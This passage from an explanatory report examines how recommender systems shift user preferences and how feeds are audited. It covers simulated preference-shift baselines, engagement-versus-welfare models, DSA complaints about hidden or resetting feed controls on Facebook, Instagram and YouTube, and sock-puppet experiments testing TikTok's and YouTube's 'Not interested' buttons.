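The formula takes the items the user chooses under the new system and compares their value to her as she is now with the value they would have had if she had changed only in the trusted way, which is the baseline. Training then rewards a system both for pleasing the user as she is and for choosing items she would have liked under the baseline.

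Carroll and colleagues try two baselines: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that picks at random, which they call "natural preference shifts". In an invented example, a fitness clip is worth 0.6 to Ruth today and was worth nothing to her when she joined. Measured from her initial preferences, the departure is 0.6. If a random feed would have given her a mild interest worth 0.2, the departure is 0.4. If a designer instead trusts any taste that Ruth would have accepted had she watched it develop, the departure could be zero. The same history can therefore look alarming or harmless depending on the baseline.

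Data can't settle which baseline is right, because each assumes that certain influences are acceptable. Using initial preferences makes Ruth's views on her first day the standard and counts everything she has learned since as damage. The researchers call this proposal "very crude" and don't want a system that tries to keep people the same. The random baseline assumes that the make-up of the catalogue is an acceptable influence. If half of all uploads are fitness clips, a random feed would push Ruth towards fitness too. Carroll and colleagues use the random baseline as a stand-in for an ideal they can't observe, a person who knows all the available content and fully controls how her own preferences change.

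The researchers tested the method only on simulated users. They deliberately made users with certain preferences more predictable, so that a system could raise engagement by shifting users toward those preferences. The table gives total scores over a simulated history.

| System trained for | Value under current preferences | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-feed preferences |
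|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term engagement alone | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Engagement plus credit for the two baselines | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first system led people to items that would have been worthless to them at the start. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell by about 30%. The paper describes that drop as slight, though a company might disagree.

These scores use the simulated users' true preferences. When the researchers estimated preferences from behaviour, they still ranked the two systems correctly, but the total for the engagement-only system was 8.91 instead of 6.33. An auditor relying on such estimates would have overrated the worse system.

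That auditor would need a working copy of the new ranking system and detailed records of what the platform offered and what people chose, preferably under several ranking systems. The records are often flawed because they begin after earlier systems have influenced the users. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they define "preferences" as whatever explains a person's next choice. If Ruth keeps clicking on clips she wishes she could resist, she prefers them by this definition.

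### Why engagement can rise while welfare falls

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts from the idea that what people do can conflict with what they want. In one example, a party guest has emptied the bowl of crisps in front of him, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love crisps, or he may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. The model divides a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and treats system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. The platform in the model wants to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

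The user watches one item after another, and four quantities determine how it goes:

- v is the average value of an item to her considered self while she is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing.
- q is the probability, after each item, that her considered self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks her impulsive self, so that she carries on automatically. The paper calls this "moreishness".

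On average she watches 1/(1 − q) items while she is still interested, and each brings a net gain of v − W. She then watches another p/(1 − p) items because she is hooked. These bring her nothing, and each costs her W. Adding the two stretches together gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second figure is negative, she foresees this and stays away. Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers welfare. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

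| Content | q | p | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| So moreish that she stays away | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Two of these rows have sessions of eight items, but welfare is 2 in one and 8 in the other. A company that compared session lengths in an experiment couldn't tell them apart. If it kept making its content more moreish, it would see engagement climb steadily until the user abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero welfare.

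If moreish content is also more valuable, welfare can rise for a while before it falls. Engagement is a reasonable guide to welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. It can also mislead without any moreishness, for example when someone watches a long series of instructional videos but needed only one short video.

Under this model, some common remedies may not work. Middleware that learns only from a user's activity would face the same ambiguity as the platform and could make the same mistake. Offering more choice may not help. If each thumbnail has a 30% chance of hooking the user, there is an 88% chance that at least one in a row of six will. But Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which a larger menu shortens sessions and raises welfare, because a user who fears getting hooked becomes choosier about staying.

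An auditor can't determine p from session lengths alone, so has to combine them with other evidence. One way to estimate the unwanted part of a session is to ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare this with how long they did. Another is to suggest breaks. People who are merely hooked tend to leave at a break, while those who are still interested carry on afterwards, so a burst of departures points to moreish content. An outsider could run the survey with volunteers who share their usage records, but would need the platform's help to insert breaks.

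The model assumes that the considered self's wishes determine welfare, but those wishes can themselves result from pressure, as in the case of the wife taught to obey her husband. It also treats tastes as fixed. If the feed has taught Ruth to value fitness clips, v has gone up, and the formula counts this as an increase in her welfare regardless of how it came about.

### Comparing a feed with the one a user agreed to

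In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) propose that a platform's personalised feed should stay close to a "baseline feed" of content the user has agreed to see, such as posts from accounts they follow. Auditors may then not have to infer what users want. They have the United States in mind, where courts tend to strike down rules that restrict speech. A rule based on each user's own choices doesn't require the government to decide which content is acceptable.

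The audit has four steps:

1. The auditor invents a set of user histories, so that the test needs no personal data.
2. For each history, the platform runs both its ranking algorithm and a baseline algorithm, and returns a feed of m posts from each.
3. The auditor fits the same statistical model to both feeds. It might describe the average and the spread of the posts' political leanings.
4. The auditor measures the gap between the two fitted models. If the gap exceeds a threshold for any history, the platform fails.

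In the simplest case, posts differ in one number with a known standard deviation σ, and a feed fails if

(difference between the averages)² / σ² > (2/m) × χ²₁(1 − α)

α is the accepted rate of false alarms, and the χ² term is a standard statistical cut-off, equal to 6.63 when α is 1%. The test then allows the averages to differ by up to 0.67 standard deviations with 30 posts, but only 0.21 with 300. A feed whose average is shifted by half a standard deviation would usually pass with 30 posts and almost certainly fail with 300.

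The threshold expresses an idea that the paper calls decision robustness. Suppose a user sees either the personalised feed or the baseline feed, then decides what to buy or how to vote. If the platform passes, nobody should be able to tell confidently from her decisions which feed she saw. Cen and colleagues prove that, for long feeds, their idealised test has a probability of at most α of wrongly flagging two feeds that come from the same source. The practical version approximates this idealised test.

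*Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) criticises the audits proposed in two earlier papers as too strict. Those audits protect a hypothetical "most gullible" user, so they report a violation as soon as that user's opinion shifts slightly. The 2022 paper proposes an alternative that follows the platform and its users over time and needs no explicit rule in advance.

The audit of Cen and colleagues may also be too lenient. Their simulations show that a feed with a shifted average passes more often if its posts are slightly more varied. They welcome this because it gives platforms a reason to show people a wider range of content. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a platform can pass the audit without losing revenue. But the proof works by adding variety in features that don't affect revenue and keeping the others at their most profitable values. Such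 a platform could pass and still show people more or less what it wanted to.

The choice of statistical model matters as well, and Cen and colleagues leave it to the auditor. An audit using a model that describes politics but not body image would pass a feed that had replaced recipes with weight-loss clips. The method also treats posts as independent draws, so it ignores their order, which is a large part of what a ranking system determines.

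An auditor can do this without source code, but must be able to run both algorithms on histories the auditor chooses. Simulated accounts are a slow substitute, since each has to build up its history by using the app. Someone also has to define the baseline, which is fairly easy on a network built around follows but much harder on TikTok, where people can watch for months without following anyone.

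Consent also has limits as a standard. Cen and colleagues accept that someone who follows conspiracy theorists will have conspiracy theories in her baseline, and that her feed can therefore show them and still pass the audit. Ruth's case is more troublesome. If six months of fitness videos lead her to follow twenty trainers, her baseline feed will also fill with fitness videos, and the two feeds will match in the audit.

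## Interface inspections and the design patterns they found

Most of these calculations need data that only the platform holds, but anyone with an account can count the taps between a feed and the setting that changes it, and copy down the wording. Researchers call a systematic version of this a walkthrough. The media scholars Light, Burgess and Duguay, whom Fabbri quotes, describe it as stepping "systematically and forensically" through an app, from registration through everyday use to giving it up. At each screen, the inspector records how many steps the user has taken, how the app words the choice, which option is the default, what the user loses by changing it, and whether the choice persists.

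Researchers can also use a walkthrough to check a company's statements against its product. Fabbri read the audit and risk reports on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, then went through all three mobile apps. Instagram had a setting for how much political content it shows, but its owner, Meta, had left that setting out of its published description of the relevant ranking system. Meta's risk report also mentioned a control over "low quality content", which he could not find in the app or in Meta's descriptions of its ranking systems.

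Inspectors already know that the option exists. A user who doesn't would have to open menus at random, so an inspector's count of steps is the minimum effort the choice could take.

### Names for obstruction

Civil society groups have used walkthroughs as evidence in complaints under the DSA. *Complaint against Meta Platforms*, by Bits of Freedom, Convocation Research + Design, EDRi and GFF, concerns Facebook and Instagram. EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) concerns YouTube. Bits of Freedom is a Dutch digital rights group, EDRi is a Brussels-based network of such groups, and GFF is a Berlin organisation that goes to court over civil liberties.

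Both complaints use terms from published lists of dark patterns. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority uses "sludge" for design that makes it hard for people to act in their own interests. The design researcher Colin Gray and colleagues use "obstruction" for making a task harder than it needs to be in order to put people off. The European Data Protection Board's term is "hindering", and its examples include dead ends, misleading information and needlessly long routes. "Interface interference" covers designs that leave every option open but favour one, for instance by preselecting it or displaying it more prominently.

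Gray's definition of obstruction requires an intention to dissuade. The DSA's preamble doesn't, since it covers practices that impair choice "either on purpose or in effect", but without intention complainants have to show an effect on people. A screenshot can't prove either one. Complainants infer the effect from the design and from the company's motive, since a profiled feed holds people's attention for longer and so sells more advertising.

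Both complaints cite a European Commission study of how people respond to dark patterns, in which vulnerable users made inconsistent choices 50.89% of the time, compared with 47.24% for average users. The complaints treat this as evidence that dark patterns harm vulnerable users more. But the gap is less than four percentage points and the study dealt with unfair commercial practices, so it is weak evidence about feed settings.

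### Facebook and Instagram: hard to find and quick to reset

The four organisations filed the complaint against Meta in April 2025 with Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, on behalf of an Irish resident who used both services. They had inspected the interfaces in February 2024, on 18 July 2024 and on 19 March 2025. Meta's non-profiled option on both services is a chronological feed.

A hidden entry point is a route to an option that people are unlikely to find unless they already know about it. On Facebook's mobile app, users had to open a menu behind three horizontal lines, choose an item labelled "Feeds" and continue to a separate page. The inspectors counted four steps on a phone and three on a computer. The extra taps take some effort, but the larger effect is probably that people don't learn they have a choice, because someone who opens Facebook and starts scrolling never sees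 the menu item.

The label "Feeds" made this worse because it doesn't indicate that the posts behind it are in date order. The complainants found no explanation on the page, only a small timestamp on each post. Instagram did better, with a switch two taps away on the home screen, but its label, "Following", also had no description. Between the second and third inspections, Meta moved "Feeds" from the bottom of Facebook's menu to the top, which makes it easier to find once someone has opened the menu.

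Both apps also had an automatic reset, which restores the platform's preferred setting after the user has chosen another. Whenever a user restarted Facebook or Instagram, the profiled feed returned, and neither app let her make the chronological feed her default. A user who opens Facebook on her phone five times a day would need 20 taps a day, or about 600 a month, to keep seeing the chronological feed.

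Bits of Freedom, Convocation Research + Design, EDRi and GFF concede that the DSA doesn't directly require platforms to let users set the non-profiled feed as their default. They derive the duty from Article 27, which lets users "select" an option and "modify" it at any time. They argue that a right to modify a selection later would be superfluous if every selection lapsed when the app closed. They also cite Article 25, which refers to repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice. Meta overrides the choice without asking again, which they consider worse. An Amsterdam court ruled against Meta over the same design in October 2025.

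The reset is harder for Meta to defend than the extra taps. Some imbalance is unavoidable, because whichever feed opens first will always take no taps, and the complainants accept that apps often place settings a few clicks deep. But when a Facebook user changes her location, privacy settings or profile photo, the change stays until she changes it again. LinkedIn, which the complainants hold up as a model, kept a user's choice of feed in the same way. The complainants want Meta to show the chosen feed on the landing page, keep it there and describe it in plain words.

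### YouTube: paying for the option

In February 2026, EDRi inspected the website and mobile apps of YouTube, which Google owns. It submitted its complaint about YouTube to the Belgian telecommunications regulator in March.

The central pattern is that opting out also removes a function the user wants. According to EDRi, people could get YouTube recommendations without profiling only by turning off YouTube History, the list that helps them find videos they have watched, and losing the records already in it. Someone halfway through a long bread-baking series would lose the record of which episodes they had seen, so they might leave profiling on just to keep their place. This makes usage figures harder to interpret, because some people who appear to prefer the profiled feed may only want the list.

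EDRi wants separate settings for storing viewing history and for using it in recommendations. It argues that a company can store the history for the user's benefit without using it to recommend content. Google might say that a single switch is natural because profiling relies on viewing history.

YouTube's opt-out was harder to find than Facebook's. It took at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app, and none of the menus mentioned a non-profiled option. People creating a new account could decline to save their history, and they saw a warning on the setup screen that this would affect tailored recommendations, including those on YouTube's home page. The warning didn't mention that this was the only way to reach a non-profiled option, or that such an option existed. Someone looking for the opt-out might therefore see the setting without recognising it.

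Unequal prominence means presenting one option as better through its size, position or wording. YouTube described turning history on as a way to "improve recommendations", and warned people who were turning it off that they might "limit or disable more personalised experiences" across Google's services. Both statements may be accurate, but they steer people by mentioning only the benefits of one choice and only the drawbacks of the other. The button for turning history off used the word "pause", which suggests that history is normally on and will resume.

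Users who completed all the steps then found no videos on YouTube's home page. The blank page makes the non-profiled service look broken, and users who blame the lack of profiling may well turn it back on. EDRi objects that everyone who opted out got the blank page, though some people would welcome it, such as those who come to look up one video and want no distractions. YouTube still recommended videos beside whatever the user was playing, so it evidently had some way to fill a page. EDRi suggests showing the most-watched videos of the past hour, day or week. It also argues that the blank page breaches Article 38, because the home page's recommender system has no non-profiled option.

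The empty page had a permanent prompt in the middle to turn history back on, which took two clicks. Repeated prompts work by wearing users down, since users have to refuse on every visit and the platform needs them to agree only once.

| Interface | Steps to the non-profiled option | Way back to profiling | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, phone | 4 | Automatic on restart | Repeating the steps on every visit |
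| Facebook, computer | 3 | Automatic on restart | Repeating the steps on every visit |
| Instagram, phone | 2 | Automatic on restart | Repeating the steps on every visit |
| YouTube, website | At least 5 | 2 clicks | Watch history and a filled home page |
| YouTube, Android | 7 | 2 clicks | Watch history and a filled home page |

Instagram's option takes the fewest steps to reach, and the one in YouTube's Android app takes the most. But Instagram's choice does not persist, so over a month a regular user would make far more taps there than someone who opted out of profiling on YouTube once. How long the choice lasts and what users give up by opting out can matter more than the number of steps.

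### Feeds with no stopping point

Unlike the patterns above, endless scroll and autoplay can keep people watching without hiding any option. They make continuing the default, so users have to act to stop rather than to load the next page or start the next video. This removes the moment when users might have asked themselves whether they wanted more. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, people who are merely hooked tend to leave during breaks, so removing breaks lengthens the part of the session that does them no good.

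*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the European Commission raised concerns about TikTok's infinite scroll and autoplay. An inspector can establish whether a feed ever ends, whether users can switch autoplay off and whether it stays off. Experiments are needed to estimate how many people would leave if the feed had a break. A feed can be endless with or without profiling, so opting out of profiling doesn't necessarily restore stopping points.

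### Five short-video apps compared

Fabbri compared the controls on Instagram, YouTube Shorts, TikTok and two Chinese apps, Douyin and Bilibili. The table summarises his comparison, and a dash means he lists no such control.

| App | How users reach the feedback controls | Reasons they can give for disliking a video | Keyword filter | Other controls | Can they amend earlier feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
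| Instagram | A "..." button and several further screens, or settings | Creator, own keywords, "uncomfortable" | Exclude | Reset; more, standard or less political and sensitive content | Yes |
| YouTube Shorts | Long press on the video | Descriptions such as "Irrelevant" or "Boring" | – | – | Yes |
| TikTok | Long press, or settings | Keyword, creator, music, descriptions such as "Repetitive" | Include or exclude | Reset; a feed of science and technology videos | Yes |
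| Douyin | Long press, or settings | Keyword, creator, music, descriptions such as "Repetitive" | Include or exclude | Slider for the share of favourite topics | – |
| Bilibili | Long press, or settings | Creator, channel, category, descriptions such as "Irrelevant" | – | Slider for the share of favourite topics | – |

Fabbri concludes that the Western apps mainly collect feedback, whereas the Chinese ones let users intervene more directly. With a slider, Ruth could ask for more cooking without rejecting fitness clips one by one. The contrast may be weaker than it appears in the table, which omits TikTok's own "Manage Topics" sliders. The Chinese apps also do worse than the Western ones in the last column. Users of all three Western apps could correct or withdraw earlier feedback, which matters if something they pressed a year ago still affects their feed.

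The sliders may not reflect a stronger commitment to users' autonomy. China has regulated recommender systems since March 2022, and Fabbri notes that its rules make platforms answerable to the central government rather than users.

Counting controls can also mislead. Instagram's audit documents list 442 signals and 55 user options across ten recommender systems, and TikTok's list 170 signals and 22 options, or about eight signals per option on each platform. But Fabbri found that most of Instagram's options were ordinary actions such as saving a post, muting an account or following someone. Few let users say what they wanted more of. Instagram did let users choose "more", "standard" or "less" political content, but Meta didn't explain how each setting affected the ranking.

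### What the paid auditors concluded

The DSA requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The first round produced 19 reports in 2024, and all but Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to the Dutch magazine Compact (2026). The accountancy firm EY audited Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, and KPMG audited TikTok. EY found Instagram and YouTube compliant with Articles 27 and 38, which cover recommender systems, while KPMG gave TikTok negative opinions on both.

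Fabbri judged that the options on TikTok and the other two apps differed only marginally, so the verdicts depended mainly on what each auditor accepted as an option. KPMG wanted a tool that let users influence the main parameters of the ranking "over and above a user interaction" such as a like. It excluded keyword filters because they only remove videos from the pool before ranking. It also excluded general settings such as language, and non-personalised feeds, which Article 38 covers separately. EY was satisfied with much the same features.

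EY also accepted YouTube's history settings as evidence that the platform offered a non-profiled option. EDRi later based its complaint on the same settings. They agree that users opt out by turning off their history, but disagree about whether this gives users the choice the law requires, which is a legal question that an inspection can't settle.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues examined the auditors' methods more closely. For *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), they analysed the four public reports, about 180 pages covering August 2023 to June 2024, and recorded what evidence the auditors cited for each duty. On the users' right to select and change a ranking option, they found three different tests:

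- For YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the options, and concluded that the options influenced the ranking.
- For Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that a switch existed and was easy to reach. The two reports were nearly identical.
- For TikTok, KPMG asked whether the options had altered recommendations appropriately throughout the whole audit period.

KPMG "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" that TikTok had made to its recommender systems, so its finding doesn't show that TikTok's controls failed. In its published response to the audit, TikTok said it would complete an assessment of its processes and strengthen its internal checks where appropriate. Fabbri found that TikTok repeated this sentence throughout the response without explaining how users' options would change.

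EY was right to test whether YouTube's controls change its recommendations, since a control matters only if it does. But the public report doesn't give the size of the change. Recommendations also vary between visits even when no setting changes, so measuring a control's effect requires a comparison account whose settings are left alone.

Solarova and colleagues noticed that the auditor who admitted a gap in the evidence gave a negative opinion, while auditors who made confident claims with little published support gave positive ones. If this pattern is general, platforms have reason to prefer less thorough auditors. Four reports from two firms are too few to establish it, particularly as KPMG wrote only one. The researchers also saw only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. Still, they plausibly attribute the inconsistency to the standard the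 auditors followed, which grew out of financial auditing, where a procedure that works today will normally work tomorrow. A recommender system keeps learning, so a test on one day is poor evidence about the rest of the year.

### Better marks in the second round

The second round of audit reports appeared in late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared 23 of them and found no negative opinions on Articles 27 and 38, down from between 13% and 25% in the first round, depending on the provision. Negative opinions on Article 25, which bans manipulative design, fell from about 26% to 5%. That 5% was a single platform, which KPMG doesn't name, that received a negative opinion for endless scroll and time-limited promotional offers.

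KPMG attributes the earlier failures on Article 27 to insufficient "controls", the auditing term for a company's internal checks. Platforms could therefore have got better audit results by improving their procedures and paperwork without changing anything that users see. Auditors still commented that platforms explained too little about how they weighted their ranking criteria and how users could change personalisation. A few months after these reports appeared, EDRi found YouTube's empty home page. The audits covered an earlier period, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other, but clean audit opinions evidently don't rule out design patterns that a short walkthrough can find. KPMG also sells audits in the market it is reviewing.

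DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X changed auditors after its first, FTI Consulting, wrote a relatively critical report. In the second round, X received only positive opinions on individual duties, some with comments, but its overall result was negative because of the Commission's open investigations. Marks improved on average across the platforms, so X's improvement may not have come from the change of auditor. But Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, whom Fabbri cites, warn that platforms may choose auditors whose benchmarks are easier to meet.

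Agreed benchmarks would reduce that temptation. Article 44 of the DSA provides for voluntary standards for the interfaces where users choose a recommender system, but nobody has written them. Fabbri quotes Prabhat Agarwal, the Commission's head of DSA enforcement, as saying in 2026 that "no one had the courage to take it up". Fabbri proposes scoring each system on how much control users have over the amount of personalisation, how finely they can adjust the ranking, and how much say they have over the diversity and reliability of what they see.

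The 2026 reports came out towards the end of the year. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe a searchable library of risk assessments and audits that their publication, Tech Policy Press, has built. Outsiders can use it to compare the documents across companies and years.

### Deterred users and unchanged rankings

A walkthrough can't measure how many people an obstacle deters. Seven steps might deter nearly everyone who wants a non-profiled feed, or only the mildly curious. To find out, researchers would need to know how many people want the option but can't find it, or give similar users routes of different lengths and compare how many finish. Platforms routinely run such comparisons when they redesign a screen, which also complicates inspections because two users may see different versions of an app on the same day.

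The presence of a control does not prove that it works. EDRi could say only that the videos YouTube recommended after a user opted out were "presumably" not based on profiling, because a personalised list and a list of popular videos can look alike to a single viewer. Platforms' explanations of their recommendations can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. A "Not interested" button could be just as unreliable, and outside researchers would need simulated accounts to test it.

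## Tests of whether feedback buttons work

To measure what a "Not interested" button does, a researcher has to know what the feed would have shown if nobody had pressed it. One way is to compare simulated accounts (sock puppets) that differ in a single action. The other is to recruit real users, have them install software that records their feeds, and randomly vary what the button does for each of them.

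*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), a study of real users' feeds on X, notes that simulated accounts give researchers precise control over behaviour, but the findings may not hold for people. Real users have years of viewing history. They also behave inconsistently, for example by rejecting a video one day and watching similar ones the next, which makes test results harder to interpret.

The simulated accounts in *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) don't follow a fixed script. They learn by trial and error which actions steer TikTok towards a chosen topic. In one experiment, the app served twice as much negative mental health content as in a comparison run. Someone like Ruth, whose feed has filled with fitness clips, has more need to know how to steer away from a topic.

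### Copying an account

Two new accounts running the same script soon build different watch histories, because chance affects which videos each one sees. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem on TikTok by copying accounts. They ran the Android app on software that imitates a phone, and recorded the data the app sent to TikTok about what an account had watched. They then sent the same data from a new account, and TikTok personalised the new account's feed as if it had watched those videos.

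To check the method, the researchers gave one account a history of interest in cooking, copied the account four times and added three accounts with no history. They then fetched the next 200 videos for each account without sending TikTok any viewing data, so the measurement would not change the feed. All four copies received far more cooking videos than the accounts with no history, and the researchers found no statistical difference between the copies and the original.

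### Three phases on TikTok

Kaplan and colleagues ran the experiment five times for each of three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting. Each run used new accounts and had three phases of 200 videos.

In the first phase, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos in the main feed. It watched every on-topic video to the end and skipped the rest within two seconds. A second account skipped everything. In the second phase, copies of the first account tried to remove the topic from their feeds. Two skipped every video, and two others pressed "Not interested" on each on-topic video after watching it. In the third phase, one account from each pair carried on as before, and the other went back to watching the topic.

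A separate test with cooking videos gives the clearest measure of the button's strength. The researchers made six copies of a cooking account and had two keep watching cooking videos, two skip them and two press "Not interested". Across 400 videos for each pair, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that pressed the button. Skipping cut the topic by about half, and pressing the button cut it by 84%, to a level that the researchers couldn't distinguish from a feed with no cooking history. The accounts that pressed the button had just watched the videos they were rejecting, so the explicit signal (pressing) outweighed the implicit one (watching) on the same video.

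The results of the fifteen full runs varied more. The table shows how prominent each topic first became in the feed, how often pressing the button worked better than skipping, and how often the topic returned when an account started watching it again.

| Topic | On-topic videos in first 200 | Same, account that skipped everything | Pressing beat skipping | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after pressing |
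|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 89 | 17 | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 76 | 3 | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 89 | 3 | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In the five runs where pressing the feedback button didn't beat skipping, the two worked about equally well. Across all 15 runs, the topic returned in 11 after skipping and in 5 after pressing.

Sports betting came back least often. This may be because TikTok restricts gambling content, or because betting clips are rare in an ordinary feed, which gives an account few chances to resume watching them. The difference could also be due to chance, since each topic had only five runs. If the topics didn't differ, a gap as wide as the one between cooking and betting after skipping would still appear about one time in six.

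Kaplan and colleagues counted a topic as having returned, which they call a relapse, only when the account that resumed watching saw significantly more of it than its twin that kept rejecting it. If the twin saw 10 on-topic videos out of 200, the other account would need to see about 25. Its feed could therefore go from 10 to 20 on-topic videos without counting as a relapse. A feed with 25 would count, although few people would say the topic dominated it when it made up only an eighth of the videos.

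ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo decided whether each video shown to the accounts was on topic by reading its description, hashtags and similar text, without seeing the video. It missed about 21% of cooking videos, 11% of fitness videos and 8% of betting videos when checked against the judgements of four of the researchers, who read the same text. The true share of cooking videos was therefore probably somewhat higher than measured in every group. The accounts also skipped the cooking videos it missed, when they should have pressed the button or watched to the end. Both the undercounting and the skipping would tend to make the groups look more alike than they should.

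### An ignored instruction or a change of mind

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026), published by the researchers' own university, reported that rejected topics may reappear within minutes of a user's last press of the button. But in the third phase, the accounts also went back to watching every on-topic video and no others. No account stopped pressing the button and then used the app neutrally, so the experiment can't show that a rejected topic comes back unprompted.

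If Ruth rejects fitness clips in March but watches a dozen to the end in May, a feed that offers her more may be giving her what she now wants. A system that never allowed for such changes would treat every passing irritation as a lasting preference.

Two studies, though, give good reason to doubt that watching a video shows a change of mind. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, studied a month of viewing records from 2022 on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. They found that people watched about the same proportion of a video whether or not they rejected it. When users rejected a video only on its second showing, they had watched it for an average of half a second the first time and nearly eleven seconds the second time before rejecting it. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), engineers at Meta, showed users the interests that the company's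 system had inferred for them. Of the interests that users rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed without being interested in it.

Some people also press the button because they don't trust themselves. A man trying to give up gambling might reject every betting clip he sees, then watch one late at night. Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, he has a desire he doesn't want to act on, and he pressed the button to guard against such lapses. If the feed treats his lapse as a new preference, it caters to the desire he was trying to resist.

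Further experiments could help to separate the two explanations.

| Extra test | Result that suggests an ignored instruction | Result that suggests a response to new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| An account stops pressing and gives every video the same few seconds | The topic returns anyway | The topic stays away |
| A brand-new account starts watching the topic at the same time as one that used to reject it | The old account's feed fills up faster, so the earlier interest outlasted the rejection | The old account's feed fills up more slowly, so the rejection still counts |
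| Accounts watch one, five or twenty on-topic videos after rejecting the topic | One video is enough | Only sustained watching brings the topic back |

None of these tests could show that anyone had changed their mind about a topic they had rejected. To establish this, researchers would have to ask real users, when the topic reappeared, whether they wanted it. A user's search for the topic would also be better evidence than its appearance in their feed.

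Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the TikTok researchers, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't work as labelled is a dark pattern and violates the DSA. His argument is weakest for the button's immediate effect, because TikTok says that pressing it limits similar content, and in the cooking test it did. The argument is stronger if users reasonably take a press to be a lasting instruction, and the European Commission has demanded that TikTok give explicit preferences more weight. Levi Kaplan advised users to press the button because it generally works better than swiping, but said the unwanted videos may still dominate their feeds.

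According to Guo and colleagues, Instagram and Facebook now store rejected interests separately from the system's own inferences. Later viewing can't overwrite a rejection, which lasts until the user withdraws it. Under that rule, the man's late-night lapse would not count as a change of mind. But people forget what they have rejected, so they need a list they can view and edit, which Instagram's "Your Algorithm" screen is meant to provide.

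### YouTube: 11% or 88%

Two earlier studies of YouTube's "Not interested" button show how much the measured effect depends on the study's design. Both tested the button in 2022, and their data collection ended about two months apart. One found that the button prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations, while the other found that it removed 88%.

The lower figure comes from *Quantitative study*, by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. In the study, 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned each of them to one of six groups. Five groups got a "Stop Recommending" button on YouTube videos, and the sixth got no button. In each of four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a different signal: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or an order to remove the video from the user's history. In the fifth group, the button did nothing.

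Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended afterwards, and called a recommendation bad if it was too similar to the rejected one. Research assistants judged more than 44,000 pairs, and a machine learning model estimated the rest. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of bad recommendations that each signal prevented:

- "Don't recommend channel": 43%
- Remove from watch history: 29%
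- "Dislike": 12%
- "Not interested": 11%

The inactive button strengthened the experiment because everyone with a button could reject videos in the same way, so the comparison shows what sending the signal added. Mozilla concedes that people's later viewing may sometimes have justified recommending videos similar to those they rejected. Random assignment should have spread that behaviour evenly across the groups, so it doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it does make it harder for the buttons to reduce similar recommendations.

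In the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*, a YouTube spokeswoman replied that the controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints because doing so could create echo chambers. She also said that Mozilla had not taken account of how the systems work.

The higher figure comes from Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They ran 140 simulated accounts, 139 of which completed the test. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics (the alt-right, opposition to religion, left-wing politics or right-wing politics). It then either did nothing or spent 40 rounds trying to remove the topic using one method. On average, "Not interested" cut the topic's share of the homepage by 88%, deleting videos from the watch history cut it by 77%, and "Don't recommend channel" cut it by 49%.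 In the accounts that did nothing, the topic's share tended to grow. "Not interested" reduced videos opposing religion from 42% of recommendations to 2%, but left-wing politics only from 28% to 10%. Each of these percentages is based on 50 recommendations, the top ten for each of five accounts, so 2% is one video.

Suppose someone would otherwise have received 100 unwanted recommendations. By Mozilla's estimate, pressing "Not interested" would leave 89 of them, and by that of Liu and colleagues it would leave 12. YouTube probably didn't change enough in two months to explain this. Several differences between the studies probably do:

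- **Amount of feedback.** The simulated accounts spent 40 rounds rejecting one topic. Mozilla's volunteers who rejected anything at all rejected about five videos each, on any subject.
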